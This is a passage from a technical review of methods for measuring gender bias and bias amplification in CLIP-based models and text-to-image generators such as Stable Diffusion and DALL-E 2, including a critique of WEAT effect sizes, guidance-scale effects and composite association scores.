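The effect size $d$ puts different models on the same scale of −2 to 2, but a large $d$ means that the scores of the two target sets hardly overlap, not that the association is strong. Dividing all four scores in the occupation example by 100 leaves $d$ at 1.79, although "engineer" is then only 0.002 closer to "man" than to "woman". Schröder and colleagues show that $d$ reaches 2 when all targets in one set have the same score and all targets in the other have its exact opposite, so scores of 0.001 and −0.001 would be enough.

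It can also miss a bias completely. If "teacher" and "nurse" scored 0.2 and 0.4, as "engineer" and "programmer" do, all four words would be nearer to "man", but $d$ would be 0. This is a serious problem when studying image generators, which may depict people in most professions as men.

Reporting the association score of each target avoids both problems. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) subtracts each statement's average similarity to female faces from its average similarity to male faces. However, if the photographs of men are closer to text in general, perhaps because of their lighting or background, every statement's score will shift toward male. Comparing two target sets cancels this shift, so researchers need both the individual scores and the difference between sets.

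Better examples help only a little. Ghate and colleagues replaced the usual pleasant and unpleasant examples with words and pictures that people had rated for pleasantness. The variance of the effect sizes fell by only 4.8% overall, though it fell by 34% when all the examples were text. The type of example also changed the direction of some results. Older people were nearer to the pleasant examples when all the examples were pictures, but younger people were nearer when all were text. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the names used to represent older people are rare in the training data, so the models may represent them poorly. *From Global to Local* (2025) likewise found that CLIP's measured social bias depends on the data used to measure it.

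Model quality also influences the scores. In Ghate and colleagues' study, models that performed better on a set of 35 image tasks tended to have larger effect sizes for flowers and insects, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.69. A low score may therefore mean that a model represents the concepts badly, not that it is free of bias. The flower and insect test did work for CLIP, with average effect sizes above 1 for every combination of pictures and text.

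The standard test also compares only two groups at a time, so three groups require three separate comparisons, and the result for one group depends on which other group it is compared with. Schröder and colleagues define bias for any number of groups. Under their definition, a target that should be neutral is biased if it is more similar, on average, to one group than to another. This detects more biases, but in practice some small difference will almost always exist, so researchers still have to decide how large a difference is too large.

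### Directions that dominate cosine similarity

Cosine similarity works best when embeddings vary about equally in all directions, but often they don't. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports that two randomly chosen embeddings in GPT-2, an older language model, have an average similarity of 0.997. Nearly all embeddings then look alike, and the differences that matter are tiny.

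Suppose a model adds a third value of 10 to every vector in the first example, so that "engineer" becomes (0.8, 0.6, 10), "man" (1, 0, 10) and "woman" (0, 1, 10). The similarities of "engineer" to "man" and "woman" are now 0.998 and 0.996, and its association score falls from 0.2 to 0.002. If every score shrinks by the same factor, $d$ stays the same. But if the third value differs between words, for example because some are rarer, it can outweigh the gender difference and raise or lower $d$.

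Ono and colleagues correct for this before running the test. They collect 100,000 embeddings from ordinary text, calculate their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and replace each embedding $x$ with

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

Subtracting the mean removes anything shared by all embeddings, such as the constant 10. The matrix then shrinks directions with large variation and stretches those with little, so that all have the same variance. In more than 30% of 70 combinations of model and test, the correction changed whether the result was significant. Some effect sizes rose and others fell, so uncorrected tests may overstate or understate bias.

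These changes don't by themselves show that the corrected results are right, because stretching a direction with little variation can magnify noise. In the models with the most uneven embeddings, the correction improved agreement with standard tests of word similarity, which is some evidence in its favour. Ono and colleagues tested only text models, but image generators may need a similar correction, since the largest activations in Stable Diffusion 3's denoiser all occur in a single dimension.

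### Why the test spread to image generators

Despite these weaknesses, the test suits generators because it needs only embeddings, not correct labels. CLIP made the test easier to adapt because it places text and images in one space. A researcher can use the same formula to compare the prompt "a photo of a doctor" with the words "man" and "woman", and then to compare the generated image with those words. *Multimodal Composite Association Score* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2023) combines four such comparisons into a single score for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

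Researchers still use association tests on generated images. *I-CARE* (2026) studies how removing a concept from a text-to-image model affects other concepts. It averages the embeddings of images made from different starting noise, which reduces the effect of random sampling, and compares the associations before and after the removal. But embeddings of generated images usually come from a separate image encoder, and any bias in that encoder becomes part of the score.

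## Measuring bias amplification from training data to output

An association score measures bias at one point in a model, such as its text encoder or its finished images. To see whether bias grew, researchers must compare two points. They first compared classifiers' training data with their predictions, and called any increase in bias "bias amplification".

### Amplification in classifiers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied two models that predict a person's gender together with something else in the picture. One model predicted activities in imSitu and the other predicted objects in COCO, the two collections that the leakage experiments later used. For an activity or object $o$ and a gender $g$, the bias score is

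$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

where $c$ counts the pictures that combine the two. Zhao and colleagues calculated this score from the training labels, which gives $b^*$, and again from the predictions for new pictures, which gives $\tilde{b}$. Women made up about 66% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the predictions, so the model amplified this bias by 18 points. (The paper's abstract gives 33% and 68%, which are the gaps between women and men.)

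The mean amplification over all activities or objects is

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\ \sum_{o\,:\,b^*(o,g) > 1/|G|} \left(\tilde{b}(o,g) - b^*(o,g)\right)$$

With two genders, the sum includes only the gender that appears in more than half of the training pictures for each activity. Mean amplification was 0.050 for imSitu and 0.036 for COCO. It was higher where the training data was more skewed. For bias scores above 0.7, it was 0.072 for activities and 0.081 for objects. However, only 46% of the activities in imSitu showed any amplification.

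*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) identifies several faults in this score, including that it ignores how common each group is overall. Men make up 56% of the people pictured with ovens in COCO, so the score treats ovens as associated with men. But men make up 71% of all the people in the data, so ovens appear disproportionately with women. The classifier exaggerated this association with women, but the score recorded a 0.10 decrease in bias.

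The score also depends on the threshold at which the classifier predicts "man". On the COCO test pictures, the classifier predicted "man" for 75.6% of people, although 71.2% were men. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold to match the true share, mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Most of the original score therefore reflected a general tendency to predict "man", not stronger links between gender and particular objects. An earlier, more complicated correction by Zhao and colleagues adjusts predictions to keep each object's gender ratio close to the one in the training data. It reduced the score only to 0.021.

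### Separating the two directions

Another fault is that a classifier can get the same score for opposite reasons. Men made up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in COCO and 83% in the predictions. The presence of a man might have led the classifier to wrongly predict a keyboard, or the presence of a keyboard might have led it to wrongly predict a man. Wang and Russakovsky compared the predictions with the true labels and found that the amplification came from the gender prediction. In pictures of men, the classifier predicted keyboards too rarely (0.20% of the time instead of 0.32%), but in pictures of keyboards, it predicted men too often (78% instead of 70%).

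Their directional score measures each effect separately. Let $A$ be the true attribute, such as gender, and $T$ the true answer to the task, such as whether the person is painting. $\hat{A}$ and $\hat{T}$ are the predictions. The change for attribute-to-task amplification is

$$\Delta_{at} = P(\hat{T}_t=1 \mid A_a=1) - P(T_t=1 \mid A_a=1)$$

and for task-to-attribute amplification it is

$$\Delta_{at} = P(\hat{A}_a=1 \mid T_t=1) - P(A_a=1 \mid T_t=1)$$

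In both cases, the final score is an average over all pairs of group and task:

$$\text{BiasAmp} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,t} s_{at}\,\Delta_{at}$$

The sign $s_{at}$, which corrects the mistake with ovens, is +1 if the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance, and −1 otherwise.

For example, Wang and Russakovsky describe a dataset in which 30 of 40 women are painting and 10 of 40 men are. Suppose three classifiers make different mistakes on it:

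- Classifier 1 gets every gender right but predicts painting for 36 women (all 30 painters and six others) and only four men.
- Classifier 2 recognises painting perfectly but labels 36 of the 40 painters as women.
- Classifier 3 makes the same mistakes about painting as classifier 1, and also labels six of the women who paint as men.

| Classifier | Zhao and colleagues' score | Attribute to task | Task to attribute |
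|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

For classifier 1, the change is 36/40 − 30/40 = 0.15 for women and 4/40 − 10/40 = −0.15 for men. Men paint less often than expected by chance, so the formula reverses the sign of their change, and the average is 0.15. The older score is the same for classifiers 1 and 2. It misses both biases in classifier 3 because they cancel out.

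Wang and Russakovsky trained networks to predict objects and gender in COCO, first with the people visible and then with the people masked. Masking lowered attribute-to-task amplification from 0.001 to −0.005 but raised task-to-attribute amplification from 0.027 to 0.049, because the network had to guess people's gender from the objects around them. The older score rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which suggested more bias overall without showing that amplification had fallen in one direction.

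### What the directional scores reveal about a network

Directional scores are output metrics because they use only labels and predictions. They can show which predictions amplify an association, but not which layer or feature is responsible. Wang and Russakovsky note that the arrow in the name of their score does not imply causation. As with leakage, the classifier may rely on an unlabelled feature that is correlated with gender.

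*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) compared directional scores with an internal measure in BLIP, an image-captioning model. The researchers used GradCAM to measure how much BLIP relied on the rest of the picture to predict gender or race as they masked more of the person. As this reliance increased, Wang and Russakovsky's task-to-attribute score rose for gender but not for race, while a new score designed for captions rose for both. The agreement is only weak evidence that the scores track what happens inside BLIP, because masking the person leaves the model with little to use except the rest of the picture.

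Amplification also varies between training runs, even when accuracy doesn't. Wang and Russakovsky trained three architectures five times each on celebrity faces and found that the confidence intervals for amplification overlapped, so they could not rank the architectures. Of 48 fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported no error bars.

A more basic limitation is that amplification has to be measured against a baseline. A classifier with perfect accuracy has no amplification, however skewed its training data. But many tasks have no correct answer, and the choice of baseline can then determine the result. Wang and Russakovsky asked a language model to fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. For the same set of answers, task-to-attribute amplification was 0.137 against equal use of "he" and "she", 0.037 against the frequencies in Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US employment statistics.

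### An audit of Stable Diffusion's components

Measuring bias amplification in image generators also requires choosing a baseline. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, used the training data as the baseline. They examined Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data, CLIP and generated images. The system is now old, but its training data, LAION-5B, was public.

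For each of about 150 occupations, they used CLIP to find training images similar to the text "A photo of the face of a" followed by the occupation, which gave 1.83 million images in total. They then generated 250 images per occupation with the same text and used a separate classifier to label apparent gender in both sets. They counted the bias as reflected if the share of women in the generated images was within four percentage points of the share in the training images. Otherwise, they counted it as amplified if the generated share was further from an even split and mitigated if it was closer.

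Stable Diffusion amplified the bias in its training images for 56% of occupations, reflected it for 22% and mitigated it for 22%. For designers, for example, the generated images were less skewed than the training images.

Some of these classifications are probably due to chance. With 250 images and a true share of women near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about six points, which is wider than the four-point limit. The way Friedrich and colleagues selected the training images may also have affected the baseline. If CLIP scores men as better matches for "firefighter" than women, it will select too many men. The training data will then look more skewed than it is, and the audit will understate amplification.

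Friedrich and colleagues tested CLIP itself with the iEAT, the association test for pictures. Pictures of men were closer to science, engineering and careers, and pictures of women were closer to arts, caregiving and family, with effect sizes of 0.57 to 0.63. Comparing White men with Black women gave larger effect sizes, from 0.99 to 1.57, but weaker statistical evidence, with p-values of 0.05 to 0.1.

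These results are weak evidence of how Stable Diffusion processes a prompt, because the iEAT tested CLIP's image encoder and not its text encoder. The two encoders were trained together, so they may share some associations, but testing this would require prompt embeddings. Friedrich and colleagues say it is difficult to attribute the change in bias to one component, because the training data, the training objective and CLIP's representations interact.

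### Short prompts and detailed captions

A bigger problem for such comparisons is that test prompts don't resemble training captions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that this difference explained much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each occupation, they measured amplification as

$$|G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

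where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images. The baseline is thus the training data's distance from an even split.

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images, which gives an amplification of 40 − 25 = 15 points. Smith and colleagues still give these figures as an example of amplification. But many training captions mention gender, and 40% of the engineers in images with such captions were women. When the caption didn't mention gender, 10% were women, the same share that Stable Diffusion produced from prompts without gender words.

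Training captions mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. They mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Captions also contain details that change the meaning of a word. "President" in the training data often refers to the head of a company or association, while Stable Diffusion tends to generate a head of state when given a short prompt.

Seshadri and colleagues tested 62 occupations with four prompts and 500 images per prompt. They then repeated the comparison with training images whose captions were more like the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

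| Training images used as the baseline | Prompts | Mean amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | Short | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | Short | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | Short | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | Short | 4.35 |
| Any caption naming the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 |
| Captions without gender words | The same captions | 2.05 |

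The 0.68 figure understates the model's amplification because many of these captions specified a gender, and the model drew that gender 98% of the time. The 2.05 figure is more informative. Compared with 8.66 for the same training images, it suggests that matching the text removes about three-quarters of the amplification.

People write short prompts and get images that are more skewed than the training images for the same occupation. The objection concerns only the cause of this skew. If the model largely reproduces the images that accompanied similar captions, a fault in the denoiser may not be the main cause. Rewriting the training captions might help, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest.

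After both restrictions on the captions, the remaining amplification depended on the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues could not separate CLIP's contribution because CLIP's training data is not public.

### Guidance

Both audits treated the generator's bias as fixed for a given prompt. It also depends on the sampler, the procedure that uses the denoiser's predictions to turn noise into an image. One of the sampler's settings is the guidance scale $w$, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The sampler then combines the two predictions:

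$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

At $w = 1$, the empty prompt cancels out and only the ordinary prediction for the prompt remains. A higher scale exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompted prediction from the unprompted one. (Some papers write the formula so that 0 means no extra guidance.)

Guidance ideally produces images $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$, where $c$ is the prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). Suppose the empty prompt gives equal numbers of men and women, but the model assigns images of men twice the probability of matching "doctor" that it assigns images of women. The ratio of men to women is then $2^w$ to 1, so with the same network weights, men make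 up 67% of the doctors at $w = 1$, 80% at $w = 2$ and 97% at $w = 5$. Real samplers only approximate this formula, but experiments have found the same trend.

*Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate 1,000 images per profession at each of five guidance scales. Lowering the scale reduced the majority gender's share, but the images also matched their prompts less well. Adding noise to the prompt's embedding in the early steps had the same two effects. A related workshop paper, *Exploring Intrinsic Fairness in Stable Diffusion* (Kim et al., 2024), attributed much of the bias to an excessive correlation between the prompt and the denoising process.

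Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, confirmed that guidance also affects current models. They divide the total bias at scale $w$ into two parts:

$$\underbrace{Q^{w} - T}_{\text{total bias}} = \underbrace{Q^{w} - Q^{w_{\text{ref}}}}_{\text{guidance bias}} + \underbrace{Q^{w_{\text{ref}}} - T}_{\text{model bias}}$$

Here $Q$ is a group's share of the images, $T$ is its target share, and $w_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference scale, usually 1 for an ordinary model. If men should make up 50% of the doctors but make up 70% at the reference scale and 90% at the user's scale, the model bias and the guidance bias are 20 points each. A different reference scale would divide the 40-point total differently, so the model bias is not a fixed property of the network either.

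In FLUX.2, a recent generator, bias increased with the guidance scale. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had trained to be fair at one scale drifted from its target at others. Kim and colleagues' method, StayFair, shifts the embedding of the empty prompt towards "male" or "female" until the predictions with the empty prompt and the actual prompt lean about equally towards one gender. Guidance exaggerates the difference between these predictions, so after the shift it no longer favours that gender. StayFair made the gender ratio more stable across scales in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. Because the method changes only the guidance step, this result is better evidence that guidance contributes to the bias than a correlation between scale and gender would be.

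### Step count and injected noise

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) also varied other sampler settings, without changing the trained networks. They measured $\rho$, the share of bias-aligned images, meaning those that follow the spurious correlation in the training data. In Biased MNIST, for example, each digit has its own background colour in a fixed share of the images, often 90%. In BFFHQ, a collection of faces, 95% of the young people are women and 95% of the old people are men.

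On both datasets, a single trained network could reduce or amplify the bias relative to its training data. With weak guidance and few steps, $\rho$ fell below its value in the dataset, while strong guidance raised it above that value. Using more steps with added noise also took $\rho$ from below the dataset's value to above it. In one Biased MNIST experiment, changing only the number of steps moved $\rho$ from 0.46 to 0.74, with little visible change in the quality of the digits. (The paper is inconsistent about the dataset's own value in this experiment, so these figures show the size of the shift but not whether it became amplification.)

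Guidance did not always strengthen the correlation in the data. With ten background colours, a high guidance scale pushed the images away from the average colour, grey, so the digit 9 lost the grey background it was supposed to have. This fits the formula, which exaggerates differences from the unprompted images whether or not those differences match the majority in the training data.

Roos and colleagues also generated portraits of lawyers with Stable Diffusion 2.1. As they increased the number of steps from 6 to 250, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell by almost a factor of four, from 5.1% to 1.3%. An automatic measure of image quality soon stopped improving, but the share of men kept rising. Roos and colleagues had no reliable figure for the gender split among lawyers in the training data, so they do not call this amplification.

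Some samplers add noise between denoising steps. Roos and colleagues expected this to produce more of the rare combinations, but in the small models it made bias-aligned images more common. Their explanation is that most paths from noise to image lead to a bias-aligned result, so a random jump between paths is more likely to land on one that does. The added noise had almost no effect at the start, before the background colour had formed, or at the end, when the image was nearly finished.

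This explanation cannot account for the result for lawyers. In the small models, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added noise, but the share of men among the lawyers rose even without added noise. Roos and colleagues also suggest that using few steps causes numerical errors that lead to rarer images. That could explain the lawyer result, but they did not test it separately.

### Initial noise

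The noise from which an image starts also influences who appears in it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew only 30 women in 1,000 pictures of CEOs, and in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim and colleagues asked whether the noise that led to those women was scattered at random or clustered together. They tested this in three steps:

1. Generate pictures with the prompt "A photo of a female CEO".
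2. Add random noise to these pictures to turn them back into starting points.
3. Denoise them again with the neutral prompt "A photo of a CEO".

Women appeared more often than with ordinary random noise. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model tends to draw women from some regions of noise, even with a neutral prompt. However, the added noise may leave traces of the original picture, and the denoiser may be restoring the woman in it. The test shows that the starting point can override the prompt's usual tendency, but not how often an ordinary random start falls in such a region.

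They also used a prompt that named the underrepresented gender for the first part of the denoising and the neutral prompt for the rest. The longer they used the first prompt, the more often that gender appeared. This is further evidence that early steps can determine gender, although the first prompt also gave the model information that the neutral prompt lacks.

### Reporting bias across sampling settings

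These experiments show that the amount of bias in a generator's output depends on its sampling settings. Friedrich and colleagues' figure of 56%, for instance, applies to the settings they used, and a different guidance scale could change some occupations from amplified to reflected or mitigated. Comparing two generators at their default settings helps people who will use those defaults, but it can't show which network learned the stronger bias. Roos and colleagues suggest that sampling with very many steps comes closest to the distribution a network has learned. Researchers could use such sampling as a common reference, though few users generate images that way.

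Rahman and colleagues propose auditing a range of guidance scales and reporting the worst result:

$$\Phi = \max_{j}\,|\rho(w_j) - \rho^*|$$

Here $\rho(w_j)$ is the average score for an attribute at scale $w_j$, such as a classifier's probability that the person is a man, and $\rho^*$ is the chosen reference, such as 0.5. The starting noise is the same at every scale, so differences between scales don't come from different random starts.

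Such an audit needs many images. With $K$ scales and $N$ images per scale, the margin of error at a confidence level of $1-\alpha$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

With five guidance scales and 250 images per scale, this gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to four points would take about 1,660 images per scale, or 8,300 for a single prompt. To avoid generating so many images, Rahman and colleagues train a small model to predict how the attribute develops during denoising at different guidance scales. An auditor can then estimate the worst gap without generating the full set, as long as the small model's predictions agree with generated images held back for testing.

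## Comparing the text stage with the image stage of a generator

Comparing training data with finished pictures can't reveal which component of a generator adds bias, so researchers also measure bias before and after the denoiser. If the text encoder's embedding of "an image of a nurse" leans slightly towards women and the pictures lean heavily towards women, the denoiser appears to have added the difference. The main difficulty is that a lean in a text embedding and a lean in a set of pictures are different quantities, and the difference between them may not be meaningful. The generators in these experiments date from 2022, but the same difficulty applies to newer ones.

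### The composite score and its four parts

Mandal and colleagues based the Multimodal Composite Association Score (MCAS) on the association score, which is positive for items nearer to men. The item can be represented by text or pictures, and so can the two genders, which gives four combinations.

| Score | What represents the item | What represents men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Image–image (II) | Generated pictures of nurses | Generated pictures of men and women |
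| Image–text prompt (ITP) | The prompt "an image of a nurse" | Generated pictures of men and women |
| Image–text attributes (IT) | Generated pictures of nurses | Words such as "he" and "she" |
| Text–text (TT) | The prompt "an image of a nurse" | Words such as "he" and "she" |

MCAS is the sum of the four. If nurses scored −0.06, −0.02, −0.03 and −0.01, their MCAS would be −0.12.

Mandal and colleagues tested DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2. They used ten words for each gender, and each generator drew 64 pictures of men and boys and 64 of women and girls. The items were 28 prompts about occupations, sports, objects and scenes. Earlier research had linked half of them to men and half to women. With 20 pictures per prompt, each generator produced 560 pictures of items and 688 pictures in all. (The 2024 paper gives the total as 668, but its own parts add up to 688.)

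The results mostly followed stereotypes, with CEOs scoring strongly towards men, and housekeepers and beauticians towards women. Mandal and colleagues found that associations were generally stronger in Stable Diffusion than in DALL-E 2, but a probable misprint exaggerates this difference. They report an average of −0.98 for Stable Diffusion's five female-linked occupations, although the scores they later published for those occupations range from −0.04 to −0.14. If the correct figure is −0.098, the average for all female-linked items changes from −0.30 to −0.08, close to DALL-E 2's −0.07. For male-linked items, the average association was stronger in DALL-E 2 (0.05) than in Stable Diffusion (0.04).

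Opposite biases can also cancel out in a sum. If the prompt leaned towards men and the pictures leaned equally towards women, MCAS could be zero, so researchers need the separate scores to compare the stages.

### Diffusion Bias and Bias Amplification

In *Generated Bias*, Mandal and colleagues combined the same four scores into two new metrics. Diffusion Bias is the difference in size between the image score and the text score:

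$$\delta = \big|\,|II| - |TT|\,\big|$$

It is meant to measure the bias that enters between the text encoder and the finished picture. Bias Amplification divides the average of the two mixed scores by the text score:

$$\alpha = \left|\frac{ITP + IT}{2\,TT}\right|$$

Here the baseline is CLIP's text score, and an α of 1 means no change. With the invented scores for nurses, δ is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, and α is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5.

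Mandal and colleagues averaged the association scores over six versions of CLIP before calculating δ and α. The table shows some of the 28 items.

| Item | DALL-E 2: MCAS | δ | α | Stable Diffusion 2: MCAS | δ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.07 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.77 |
| Programmer | 0.07 | 0.00 | 1.49 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.17 |
| Rugby | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.94 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.61 |
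| Snowboarding | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.49 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 1.61 |
| Nurse | −0.10 | 0.06 | 5.48 | −0.10 | 0.06 | 7.04 |
| Housekeeper | −0.13 | 0.08 | 8.97 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 6.69 |
| Make-up kit | −0.10 | 0.07 | 4.78 | −0.13 | 0.10 | 2.90 |
| Badminton | −0.01 | 0.01 | 1.16 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 1.19 |
| Shopping | −0.09 | 0.06 | 22.61 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 22.08 |
| Gymnastics | −0.06 | 0.05 | 26.06 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 26.02 |

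The mean δ was 0.01 for male-linked items and 0.05 for female-linked items in both generators. The mean α for female-linked items was 10.0 in DALL-E 2 and 11.25 in Stable Diffusion 2. For male-linked items in DALL-E 2, it was 1.47. Mandal and colleagues conclude that both systems amplify gender bias, that the diffusion process contributes to it, and that Stable Diffusion 2 is more prone to it.

The reported mean α for male-linked items in Stable Diffusion 2 is 3.15, which can't be right because the highest reported value for those items is 2.87. The individual values average about 1.7. With that correction, the mean α is between six and seven times as high for female-linked items as for male-linked items in both generators.

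The evidence that Stable Diffusion 2 is more biased than DALL-E 2 is weak. The two models have the same mean δ to two decimal places. Stable Diffusion 2 has a higher α for at least 17 of the 28 items, but a few extreme values strongly influence the means. The median α for female-linked items is slightly lower in Stable Diffusion 2 (6.9) than in DALL-E 2 (7.2).

### Where the two formulas fail

The absolute values in δ remove information about direction. If the text score is 0.05 and the image score is −0.05, the bias has reversed between the two stages, but δ is zero. A text score of 0.05 also gives a δ of 0.03 whether the image score is 0.08 or 0.02, so a denoiser that reduces bias can get the same score as one that adds it.

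α is unstable when the text score is close to zero, because its denominator is twice that score. Gymnastics has the highest α in both generators, and the two values are almost identical. The text score depends only on the words and on CLIP, so it is the same for both generators. For gymnastics, the published figures imply that it was at most about 0.0025 and probably much less. If it was 0.0004 and the two mixed scores added up to 0.02, α would be 0.02/0.0008 = 25. With a text score of 0.0008, an equally negligible association, α would be only 12.5.

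A small text score may also explain why female-linked items have such high α values. The DALL-E 2 figures imply a text score of about 0.015 for doctors, but only 0.002 to 0.005 in magnitude for nurses. CLIP may place all of these prompts slightly nearer to the male words. This shift would raise the text score for doctors and bring the score for nurses closer to zero, making α much larger for nurses even if the denoiser treated both jobs alike. Scoring a prompt such as "an image of a person" would show whether the shift exists.

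Mandal and colleagues also found that α rises steeply once δ exceeds 0.02, and they treat diffusion bias as a contributing cause of amplification. But both formulas contain the text score. As that score approaches zero, δ approaches the full size of the image score and α grows without limit. The two metrics would therefore tend to be high together even if neither caused the other.

ITP, which is half of α's numerator, doesn't involve the pictures under study. It compares the prompt about nurses with pictures of men and women, so it would stay the same if the generator started drawing only male nurses.

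Finally, δ and α are closer to output metrics that use CLIP to measure bias than to internal metrics. They are computed from prompts, finished pictures and embeddings from separate copies of CLIP, not from activations in either generator. Mandal and colleagues assume that these embeddings resemble those inside the generators, because both generators use CLIP. But none of the six CLIP versions they use is the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2, which is OpenCLIP ViT-H. Even the right version would not be enough by itself, because CLIP compares a text with an image using a single vector for the whole text, while the denoiser receives a separate vector for each word.

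### Tracing a prompt through the generator

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) took measurements inside the generator. They used prompts in sets of three, such as "a person playing an instrument", "a man playing an instrument" and "a woman playing an instrument". Most came from four collections of image captions, and ChatGPT wrote another 811 sentences about professions. They reported fuller results in an extended version, *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025).

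For each set of prompts, they went through these steps:

1. Generate a picture from each prompt with the same seed, so that all three start from identical noise.
2. Record the text embedding, the final latent (the denoiser's result before decoding) and the picture.
3. At each of these points, calculate the cosine similarity between the neutral version and the feminine one, and between the neutral version and the masculine one.

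They compared the pictures with six measures, ranging from pixel structure to embeddings from external image networks. The table shows the results for one of these networks, DINO. Each pair lists the similarity to the feminine version first, then the similarity to the masculine version.

| Model and prompts | Text embedding | Final latent | Picture (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, web captions | 0.909, 0.931 | 0.770, 0.798 | 0.543, 0.576 |
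| Stable Diffusion 2.0, web captions | 0.980, 0.982 | 0.767, 0.790 | 0.545, 0.581 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, professions | 0.854, 0.862 | 0.765, 0.783 | 0.528, 0.555 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, professions | 0.85784, 0.85783 | 0.766, 0.779 | 0.537, 0.556 |

The neutral version was nearly always closer to the masculine one than to the feminine one. To check that this wasn't due to a few unusual seeds, Wu and colleagues generated pictures from one set of prompts with 1,000 seeds. The latents for "person" had an average similarity of 0.829 to those for "man" and 0.789 to those for "woman".

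They describe the pattern as consistent across all datasets and models. But when similarity was measured with CLIP, the neutral images were slightly closer to the feminine ones for two of the four caption datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, in all three versions of Stable Diffusion. For Flickr30k in version 2.0, the neutral images had a similarity of 0.833 to the feminine images and 0.826 to the masculine ones. The direction of the result therefore depends partly on the network used to measure it.

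Wu and colleagues conclude that gender bias originates in the text embedding and persists through the generation process. Their design can't establish that the bias originates there. Only the prompt differs within each set, so any consistent difference between the pictures has to enter through the text encoder. That would be true even if the encoder represented "man" and "woman" without any stereotype and the denoiser added every stereotype itself.

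The profession prompts in Stable Diffusion 2.0 also don't fit the simple account that the bias is already in the text embedding. Their text embeddings were equally similar to both gendered versions, but their final latents were closer to the masculine one. Either the denoiser introduced the bias, or the text embeddings contained a difference that cosine similarity missed. The second explanation is plausible because cosine similarity reduces the comparison of whole prompts to a single number. For professions, the researchers inserted "male" or "female" instead of replacing a word, which shifts every later word by one place. That may have lowered both similarities and hidden a small difference between them.

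### Objects the prompt didn't mention

The word "woman" in a prompt changes other parts of the picture as well as the person. To study these changes, Wu and colleagues used a detector to find objects in the pictures and classified each object in two ways. An object is explicit if the prompt names it. It is guided if most of it (at least 70% of its pixels, for ordinary objects) lies within the region that the denoiser's cross-attention layers link to some word in the prompt.

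In an image generated from the prompt "young women having a picnic at the park during daytime", a basket is guided because it lies in the region linked to "picnic", but it is not explicit because the prompt doesn't mention it. The park is explicit but not guided. Grass is neither, and the generator adds it to complete the scene.

Objects that the prompt didn't name varied significantly with gender in every dataset and every model, whether or not the objects were guided. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, for example, prompts from Flickr30k produced more children, families and salads with feminine wording and more skateboarders and golfers with masculine wording. Wu and colleagues measured the share of each object's appearances that came from the masculine prompts, where 0.5 means no difference. The share was 0.31 for children, 0.11 for families and 0.86 for golfers. Differences in clothing were larger,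 with 0.98 for suits and 0.02 for bikini tops.

The objects in pictures from neutral prompts were also more similar to those from masculine prompts than to those from feminine prompts, in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. An audit that counts only faces could miss this kind of bias, because a generator could draw equal numbers of men and women and still place them in stereotyped surroundings.

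For objects that the prompt named, Wu and colleagues found no significant gender difference in four of the five datasets. They suggest naming more objects in prompts to reduce gender disparity. The exception was COCO, which had 51,219 sets of prompts, three times as many as the next largest dataset. Named objects may differ by gender in the other datasets too, but by too little for smaller samples to detect. Only 15% of the profession pictures contained any object that was both named and guided.

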